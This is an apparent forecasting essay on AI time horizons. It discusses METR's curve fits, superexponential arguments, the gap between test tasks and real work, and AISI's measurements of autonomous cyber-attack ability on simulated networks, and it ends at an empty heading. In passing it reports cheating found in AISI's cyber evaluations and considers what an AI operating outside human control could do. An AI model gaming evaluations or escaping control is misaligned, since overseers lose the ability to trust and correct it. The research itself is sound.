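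Both may be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's internal capability index in several ways. One version that matched the data well had a jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Measuring several models after a jump, without changing the method again, would help settle how much of the speed-up lasts.

### METR's comparison of curves

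In its 2025 paper, METR compared three curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025: a straight line in hours, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which steepens until it reaches infinity on a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two.

METR did not fit a logistic curve, the S-shape of growth that eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and METR explains that with data from that part alone, small changes in the measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The lack of a logistic fit is therefore not evidence that horizons will keep growing.

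The comparison predates o3 and every later model, and the newer data have weakened its conclusion. METR noted in January 2026 that the trend since 2019 had become slightly less linear on a logarithmic chart. A single exponential over the whole period is now hard to defend because GPT-6 Astra's horizon is so far above it. But an exponential whose growth rate changed once fits the newer models about as well as a curve whose growth rate has been rising all along. Faisal writes that METR's November update found the exponential trend unbroken, but this doesn't settle which curve is right, because a gently accelerating curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart over a year or two.

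### Arguments for accelerating growth

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) makes the case for superexponential growth. Its main argument is that if AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their time horizon will then have no upper limit. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so the real curve would at some point have to rise faster than an exponential.

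This argument depends on what a horizon means. METR's measure does not test whether an AI does better than people would, which matters for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which many other able mathematicians had failed to prove. An AI that failed at a comparable problem might still be as capable as any human mathematician. On METR's definition, such an AI could have a finite horizon, and horizons could keep growing exponentially indefinitely. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the argument depends on this interpretation, and its model lets users choose an exponential or a slower curve.

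Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, the argument doesn't establish when growth will become faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reaches a work decade and accelerate only afterwards. In that case, someone forecasting when the horizon will reach a work month would have no reason to change their forecast.

Another argument for accelerating growth concerns skills. An agent that can work for an hour but not for ten must lack a skill that matters only on longer tasks, such as keeping track of a plan. Going from one work year to ten may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to ten. If AI systems acquire skills at a steady rate, later doublings of the time horizon would take less time.

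The evidence for this is thin. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data ends at 30 minutes. Very long projects may also require abilities that short ones hardly test, such as learning a new field on the job or recognising after three months that the plan was wrong.

The argument with the most recent evidence is that AI speeds up its own development. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A forecaster has to avoid counting this effect twice. If AI assistance has already shortened the doubling time to 3.6 months, that figure includes its effect so far, and only further increases in assistance justify a steeper curve.

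### Calculating with shrinking doubling times

The simplest superexponential curve makes each doubling take a fixed fraction *s* less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes *D* months, the one after takes *D*(1 − *s*), the third *D*(1 − *s*)², and so on. Adding up *n* of them gives

$$\text{months to target} = D\,\frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s}.$$

As *n* grows, (1 − *s*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *D*/*s*, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If *s* is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

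The table applies this formula to the 40-hour example, with *D* = 3.6 months and the count starting in mid-September 2026.

| *s* | Work month, 2.06 doublings | Work year, 5.64 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7.8 months: May 2027 | 26 months: November 2028 | Never |
| 0 (steady growth) | 7.4 months: April 2027 | 20 months: May 2028 | Never |
| 0.1 | 7.0 months: April 2027 | 16 months: January 2028 | 36 months: September 2029 |
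| 0.2 | 6.6 months: April 2027 | 13 months: October 2027 | 18 months: March 2028 |

For a work-month threshold, the choice of *s* barely changes the date, and the uncertainty in the starting horizon has a far larger effect. For a work-year threshold, going from steady growth to *s* = 0.2 brings the date forward by seven months. With *s* = 0.2, the horizon becomes infinite only five months after it reaches a work year, so the choice of hazard length makes little difference beyond that point.

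The formula uses the length of the next doubling, but a fitted trend gives the average length of past doublings. If doublings have been getting shorter, the next one will be shorter than that average. A forecaster who combines *s* = 0.1 with an average from the past two years will therefore get dates later than the accelerating curve implies.

A constant *s* turns out to be a hyperbola in disguise. After each doubling, the time remaining until infinity is 1 − *s* times what it was before, which is what happens when the horizon *H* grows according to

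$$\frac{dH}{dt} = kH^{\,r}, \qquad r = 1-\log_2(1-s).$$

With *s* = 0, *r* is 1 and growth is exponential. An *s* of 0.1 corresponds to *r* = 1.15, and 0.2 to *r* = 1.32. The simplest hyperbola, in which the horizon is inversely proportional to the time remaining, has *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 2. If a curve that sharp fit the data poorly, that would be little evidence against milder acceleration.

### How little the data say about *s*

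A rough calculation shows how weakly the measurements constrain *s*. It uses METR's January estimate of a 3.5-minute horizon for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and assumes a horizon for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For each value of *s*, one curve passes through both points. The table gives the horizon each curve implies for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR measured that model's horizon at 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours.

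| Assumed horizon of GPT-6 Astra | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 40 hours | 8.9 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 92 hours | 17 hours | 7.1 hours | 2.4 hours |

If the 40-hour figure is right, the curve that passes through Opus 4.5's estimate has an *s* of about 0.08. If the figure is really 17 hours, *s* is about −0.04, which means growth has been slowing slightly since GPT-4. If it is 92 hours, *s* is about 0.13. Uncertainty about how long people take on the newest tasks is enough to change whether the curve bends up or down.

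The column for *s* = 0.2 looks ruled out only if GPT-4's estimate is accurate, and METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. If GPT-4's horizon is 6.9 minutes and GPT-6 Astra's is 40 hours, a curve with *s* = 0.2 implies about three hours for Opus 4.5, just inside that model's interval. A single change in the growth rate in 2024 or 2025 would also give a positive *s* in this calculation, even if the doubling time had been constant since. More models with well-measured horizons would narrow the range, but the newest models always affect *s* most and have the least reliable estimates.

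### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling took about 10% less time than the last. In June 2025, a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecast gave little justification for this shape, that the shape matched the historical data poorly, and that the starting horizon had too little effect on the result.

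The formula shows why the starting horizon matters so little when growth accelerates. Lowering the start from 40 hours to 40 minutes adds 5.9 doublings. Under steady growth at 3.6 months per doubling, this delays a work-year horizon by 21 months. With *s* = 0.1, the delay is only nine months, and an infinite horizon remains *D*/*s* months away. A forecaster who adopts such a curve therefore sets a latest possible date for reaching any horizon before measuring a single model.

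Replying for the authors, Eli Lifland accepted some corrections to the model but defended the superexponential curve as a reasonable judgement, given the conceptual arguments for it. titotal was right that a few years of noisy horizons could not establish a 10% reduction per doubling. But the data did not establish *s* = 0 either, so choosing that value is also a judgement. It would have been a mistake for the authors to present their result as a finding from METR's data.

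The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than the old model did, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Lifland wrote in the new model's write-up that his earlier median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the old model's December 2028. He had chosen a later date than the model's to allow for mistakes he did not know about.

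Unlike a calendar curve, the new model also separates how horizons depend on effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) from how fast effective compute will grow. If companies ran short of chips, each doubling of the horizon could take longer than the last even while needing less additional compute.

The separation did not resolve the disagreement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method has a "huge" weakness, which is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is and so make vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. In November the group moved its dates much earlier again, but it relied mainly on METR's findings at Anthropic, so the change does not show that the 2025 curve was right.

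### Reinforcement learning, money and chips

The case for slower growth is that reinforcement learning, which probably made recent growth so fast, becomes harder to expand as it takes up more of the computing power for training. It used to take a small share, so companies could expand it with little extra computing power. Using ten times as much raises the total by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. Once the share is large, horizons can grow only as fast as companies can add computing power or find better methods.

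*METR Time Horizons* predicted on these grounds that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. A forecaster can treat such a slowdown as another trend break and count the doublings on each side. If the horizon in the 40-hour example doubles once more in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes seven months, the work-month date moves from April to August 2027 and the work-year date from May 2028 to September 2029.

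The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. That counts against the predicted timing, but the reasoning could still prove correct later. Even then, a slowdown would not erase the extra growth. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months make horizons about ten times as long as the old rate would have, which is equivalent to two additional years of progress at the old rate.

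Spending and physical supply would limit growth more gradually. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons did. If compute growth fell to twofold a year and horizons grew at the same rate, horizons would double every 12 months. A horizon starting at 40 hours would then reach one work-year in 2032. This case is pessimistic about growth, since horizons grew much faster than compute in 2024 and 2025.

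According to the post's forecast, scaling will become prohibitively expensive after 2030, when it would cost trillions of dollars. At the current doubling time, agents would reach a work-year horizon well before then. An affordability limit in 2030 would therefore change few of the dates in the 40-hour example, but it matters a lot for a forecaster who already expects slow growth. Shortages of electricity or chips could limit scaling sooner.

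When METR examined Anthropic in 2026, it saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the later speed-up is a return to normal.

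Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more computing power for experiments. He still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, and that some new algorithms may work only at larger training scales. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the doubling time will lengthen when spending growth slows, whereas a speed-up caused mainly by AI assistance could continue for a while afterward.

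### The time each generation takes

Accelerating growth is limited by what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time, which is the length of one cycle of AI helping to build better AI. Ord shows that capabilities can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the generation time is fixed, each generation may improve by more than the last, but only a finite number of generations fit before any date.

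Growth can therefore be faster than exponential forever without heading for a vertical line. Ord's example replaces the power of *A*, a measure of AI capability, with a slightly weaker term:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A.$$

Here the logarithm of *A* itself grows exponentially. The growth rate keeps rising, yet *A* is finite on every date.

The constant-*s* curve becomes implausible only in its later doublings. With *s* = 0.1 and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the sixth doubling takes 2.1 months, about as long as the gap between some recent releases. The twentieth takes two weeks and the thirtieth five days. A single model generation could deliver several doublings, so the generation time does not set a minimum for the doubling time. But training and testing a model takes time even if AI does all the research. The infinite horizon in September 2029 depends on generations becoming implausibly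 short, but the work-year date of January 2028 does not. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use the curve for the work-year date and ignore the date it gives for an infinite horizon.

### Deliberate limits

Companies or governments could also decide to slow development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that pacing or pausing frontier development would delay such dates. A complete six-month pause would flatten the curve and delay every later date by up to six months. A limit on the rate of progress would lengthen the doubling time for as long as the limit lasted, so distant thresholds would be delayed more than near ones.

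The evidence so far consists mostly of proposals. *AI #196*, by Zvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI suggested pacing development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit might affect horizons less than intended, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. The effect also depends on what the limit covers. If companies delayed releases but kept training, the public trend would flatten while internal models continued on the old trend, and a forecaster using public data would predict that internal models will reach hazardous capabilities later than they actually would.

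## Correcting for the difference between test tasks and real work

Whichever curve a forecaster chooses, it describes how agents perform on test tasks. They do worse on the work people actually give them, so the forecast also needs a correction for the real-work gap. If the gap is a fixed factor *G* and the doubling time is *D* months, the correction delays every date by

$$D \times \log_2 G \ \text{months}.$$

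If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap between test tasks and real work delays the projected date by a year, and a hundredfold gap delays it by two. The gap may also be growing, which is harder to correct for.

### Why agents do better on tests

METR's test tasks are self-contained and scored by computer, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change as people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Real settings also change without the worker doing anything. For example, a colleague might rewrite a file while the programmer working on it is at lunch. Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that its test environments mostly stay the same until the agent acts.

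Much of the gap may come from how well the humans know the project. An employee who knows it finishes sooner than METR's contractors would, so the same job counts as a shorter task when the employee is the one timed. The agent has only what it can find or what somebody has written down for it.

Kwa and colleagues scored every task that takes a person a minute or more on 16 "messiness factors". Agents did worse on the messier half of the tasks, where, according to Witkin, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. He thinks there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result. The result is good evidence of a gap between test tasks and real work, but it doesn't show how large the gap is today, because the best models then had horizons of two hours or less. If the messier tasks were also longer, part of the difference in success rates came from their length.

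METR also found that agents' success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Maintainers of software projects rejected about half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench, a common test of bug fixing, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. A loss like this doesn't shorten the horizon by a fixed factor. If reviewers rejected half of passing work regardless of length, an agent could never succeed more than 50% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. In practice, reviewers would often ask for changes and get them. The loss also matters less for some hazards than for ordinary software, since a working exploit doesn't need anyone's approval.

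### Work that needs judgement

The models' poor results on the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update can't be put on the time-horizon scale. Opus 5.5 was borderline at designing evaluations, and the models of a year earlier were clearly below the bar. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, or say how far a borderline design is from a useful one. METR's Matt Putz, whom Faisal quotes, called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks and that much more work was needed.

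Judgement may also be improving more slowly than coding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Using a 3.6-month doubling time for judgement-heavy work therefore means assuming a growth rate that nobody has measured for such work.

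However, some real work is as tidy as a test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

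At METR's rate, those gains equal 16 and 24 hours of human work, about as long as the longest test horizons METR had reported in spring 2026. METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain, and the project's maintainer found many of the models' ideas unoriginal. Still, the trial suggests that the gap can be small on a real project if success is measured with a stopwatch.

### Success rates inside AI companies

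OpenAI provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary work. It estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

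These lengths are estimates. For its first report, in September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' tasks as successes or failures, and grouped them by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI then updated its method, and the November figures are for work that agents did alone.

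The classifier probably makes agents look somewhat better than they are. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, and the classifier may miss some of these mistakes. Excluding uncertain outcomes could have the same effect, since agents tend to be weakest where results are hard to check.

Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google DeepMind published a very similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, but for only one period. The chart therefore shows the level in that period but not the trend over time.

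OpenAI's two pairs of percentages are enough for a rough estimate of real-work horizons. The calculation below uses the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits METR's curve to the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

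At 50% success, the real-work horizon in October was about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for test tasks. That gap is 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at the current doubling rate. It had widened by about half since March because test horizons doubled faster than real-work horizons. At 80% success, the real-work horizon hardly grew.

### Naam's argument

Naam argues that forecasts based on test tasks badly overstate both what agents can do now and how fast they are improving. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the figure in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high.

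His benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. Multiplying his numbers back gives 80% horizons of 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the usual fivefold ratio imply an 80% horizon of eight hours. But an error of five index points would double or halve the gap.

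A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. In the 40-hour example, it moves the date of a work-month horizon at 80% success from January 2028 to July 2029. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for a fixed gap, even a hundredfold one. His stronger claim is that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than test horizons. The table shows how much the growth rate matters, starting from a horizon of 16 minutes in mid-October 2026.

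| Doubling time on real work | Work week, 80% success | Work month, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | December 2028 | July 2029 |
| 7 months | January 2031 | March 2032 |
| 12 months | January 2034 | January 2036 |

If the time horizon doubled every 7 months instead of every 3.6, the work-month date would come 32 months later, a considerably longer delay than the 33-fold gap causes. If it doubled every 19 months, as OpenAI's two length bands imply, the date would be in 2041.

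### How fast is the gap widening?

Faisal reports that, in Naam's analysis, the gap has roughly tripled since June. This makes more sense if Naam was comparing real work with a steeper curve than METR's current trend, such as the AI 2027 scenario. METR's trend doubles every 3.6 months, so the test horizon would have grown only 2.2-fold in the four months from June to October, when Naam's OpenAI series ends. The gap could have tripled in that time only if agents had become worse at real work, but Naam describes slow growth.

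The growth rate at 80% success is also very sensitive to small errors. If agents had completed 32% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes, and the doubling time would be six months instead of 19. A lower success rate on long tasks raises the 80% horizon here because it makes the fitted curve steeper. Naam had more of OpenAI's data, including monthly figures, so his estimate should be more reliable than this one. But he compares June with October, and four months is a short time to establish a trend.

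Changes in what researchers ask for could easily produce an error of a few percentage points. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If researchers now hand over harder four-hour jobs than they did in March, success rates understate the improvement. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Someone directing 16 agents has less time to explain each job and loses little if one fails.

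Selection probably has the opposite effect on the level. People don't give agents work they expect them to do badly, so success rates are likely higher on delegated tasks than they would be across all research. In OpenAI's September data, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

### How much of the 33-fold gap is real?

Tasks that no agent could complete lower measured horizons especially sharply at 80% success. With a slope of β = 1, the measured 80% horizon halves if a tenth of the tasks are impossible, and falls to zero if a fifth are. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and says the uncertainty barely affects his conclusions. He does not describe the Google figure as adjusted, so the two figures, nine and 16 minutes, may not be comparable.

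Averaging different kinds of work causes a similar problem. If agents always failed at a quarter of a company's jobs and always succeeded at the rest, they would succeed 75% of the time at every task length and never reach 80%. OpenAI's success rates do vary a lot between kinds of work. An average horizon helps predict how an agent will do on a randomly chosen OpenAI task, but a hazard may consist entirely of work agents do well, or entirely of work they do badly.

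Another part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. OpenAI says only that its task lengths are the time a human would take. If it means its own researchers, who know the code, the same tasks would take newcomers much longer. In METR's small comparison, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would account for most of a 33-fold gap and leave a factor of 2 to 7. Naam replies that METR's allowance for specialists was tenfold at most, and that his gaps are larger. Even so, a tenfold allowance leaves only a factor of 3.3, or about six months at the current rate. A forecaster who has already stated the hazard threshold in newcomers' hours should apply only the remaining factor, because applying the full 33 would count the same difference twice.

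METR has never presented its time horizons as a measure of everyday work, and it has argued that benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez cites METR's example of mathematics, where improvement in AI's test scores has not sped up much even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Naam is therefore right that test horizons greatly exceed what agents can do unaided inside these companies, and forecasts that ignore this gap give dates too early for such work. His evidence on growth is much weaker. It covers a few months at one company, where the tasks changed along with the agents. OpenAI's figures also imply quite rapid growth at 50% success.

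### Witkin's critique and other domains

Witkin adds that models may have seen some of the answers. Most of METR's original tasks longer than a minute came from the HCAST collection, and about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. METR used only part of the collection, so Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families METR included. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public. Memorised answers would lengthen test horizons without helping on new work, widening the gap between test and real-work performance. They would distort the trend only if newer models benefited more than older ones, which is possible but can't be inferred from his count.

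He also objects that METR paid its human testers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly, which would make tasks look longer than they are. But METR also paid bonuses for speed. The fastest person to complete a task received a bonus of their hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. On a task averaging four hours, someone earning $100 an hour would get $400 for being fastest, as much as they would earn by taking four extra hours. The payment scheme is therefore weak evidence that the human times are too long.

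METR later studied horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends at different levels. A domain whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's is ten doublings behind, or three years at the current rate. This supports treating the gap between test tasks and real work as a fixed delay, since a domain can be far behind software and still improve at a similar pace. The support is partial because performance on another domain's tests may also differ from performance on its everyday work.

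### Which hazards need the correction?

The correction should be small for work that resembles METR's tests, such as searching copied software for flaws or setting up servers to keep a model running. Making training code faster is also fairly close to a test task, and the speedrun suggests a modest gap there.

Running a business, sustaining a long fraud and directing a research program have little in common with the test tasks. Directing research, for example, depends on judgement and on knowledge that insiders often haven't written down. For work like this, an 18-month delay behind test performance is a reasonable starting assumption, but the possibility that time horizons grow more slowly on such work deserves more attention than the exact length of the delay.

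The correction also depends on whether a person is helping. In September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone. A criminal can explain the job and step in when the agent gets stuck, so agents may be useful for crime well before they could do the same work alone. An AI operating outside human control would have no such help, so the unaided success rates are the better guide to what it could do.

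Attacks on computer networks fall between the tidy and messy cases. An agent can usually tell whether a password works or a program has run, but defenders may notice the agent and respond. Forecasts for such attacks need a separate allowance for defenders because many of the tests they rely on use undefended networks.

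## Cyber attack capability: projections and results

Extrapolation has had its clearest test so far on cyber attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the growth rate of cyber time horizons in November 2025 and again in February 2026. Much stronger models came out within months, and both estimates turned out too low. OpenAI has since rated two of its models at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework, so we can also ask when a forecaster would have expected models to reach that level.

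### How AISI measures a cyber horizon

AISI bases its time horizons on a suite of narrow tasks that each require an agent to find and exploit a security weakness in a small, self-contained system. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full suite has 96 tasks. They range from tasks suitable for someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security to tasks that require ten or more years of experience.

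AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses measured completion times from human experts for over a third of its tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

AISI's headline figure is the 80% horizon, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the newest models can do.

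### Two trend lines and the models that beat them

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. The February estimate looked fairly solid, since leaving any one model out of the fit gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

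Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April. On the first line, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.5 from November to April, and on the second by 2.1. Both models were well above both lines. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

These near-perfect scores make it hard to tell how far the models were above the trend lines. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an analysis from summer 2026, puts the frontier time horizon at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens. Extending the two trend lines from the 16 minutes of Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months before GPT-5.5, gives 29 and 45 minutes by April.

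Two hours is 7.5 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, but that ratio overstates the frontier's growth because Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best cyber models at the time. If the best model then had a horizon of 32 minutes, the frontier horizon grew 3.75-fold, doubling every 3.7 months. But two hours seems low for a model that never failed a task of eight hours or more. Cheating also complicates the estimate, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

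In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Later results favour the faster trend. On 1 December, AISI wrote that there was no evidence the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them. Those statements rest mostly on simulated attacks, which AISI does not use to estimate horizons, so they don't give a new doubling time.

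### The token budget changes both the level and the slope

Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases AISI's estimate of the frontier time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. This change in the test alone adds 2.8 doublings, equivalent to 13 months of growth at the February rate.

The larger token budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released in the year before the analysis, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A doubling time of 4.7 months with the small budget would become about 2.9 months with the large one, so the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

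A fixed token limit constrains agents most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

A forecaster dating a hazard should use the larger token budget where possible, since it is closer to what an attacker can afford. AISI reports that 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. But with larger budgets, models also reach the test's ceiling sooner. With no limit, the best models succeed so often on AISI's suite that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

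### Other estimates of cyber horizons

The first public estimate came from Peters (2025), an independent researcher. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks, which would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) listed weaknesses in this work, including that each model had only one attempt per task.

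Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which repeated the exercise with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with two million tokens, and that ten million tokens raised the estimate to 10.5 hours.

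| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

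Apart from AISI's first estimate, the estimated doubling times for recent years lie between 4.2 and 5.7 months. The studies used different tasks and experts but many of the same models, so they are only partly independent. They suggest that cyber ability has grown about as fast as software ability in general, which makes METR's trend a reasonable substitute where cyber data are missing.

The levels agree much less well. The increase from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 amounts to almost five doublings in well under a year, whereas Peters' trend implies about two. Most of the difference probably comes from the change in method. Joining the two studies into one trend line would therefore show a sharp acceleration that neither study reports.

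### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

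No model had finished either range before April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial equipment.

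In May, a month after the first results, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had meanwhile completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's May figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 of 10.

A forecaster using METR's horizons would have dated the first of these results well. On METR's logistic curve with β = 1, a model with a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task has a 50% horizon of 8.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, so the forecaster would have expected 8.6 hours in February 2026 if horizons doubled every 131 days, or in April if they doubled every seven months.

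A 60% chance of success corresponds to a horizon of 30 hours, which the faster trend does not reach until October. The later version of Mythos Preview therefore achieved this success rate about five months earlier than that trend projects. But six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 26% and 88%, so the gap could be smaller.

These results also depend on the token budget. No model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator using the token limit from AISI's narrow suite would have seen no completions. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

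### Zero Energy

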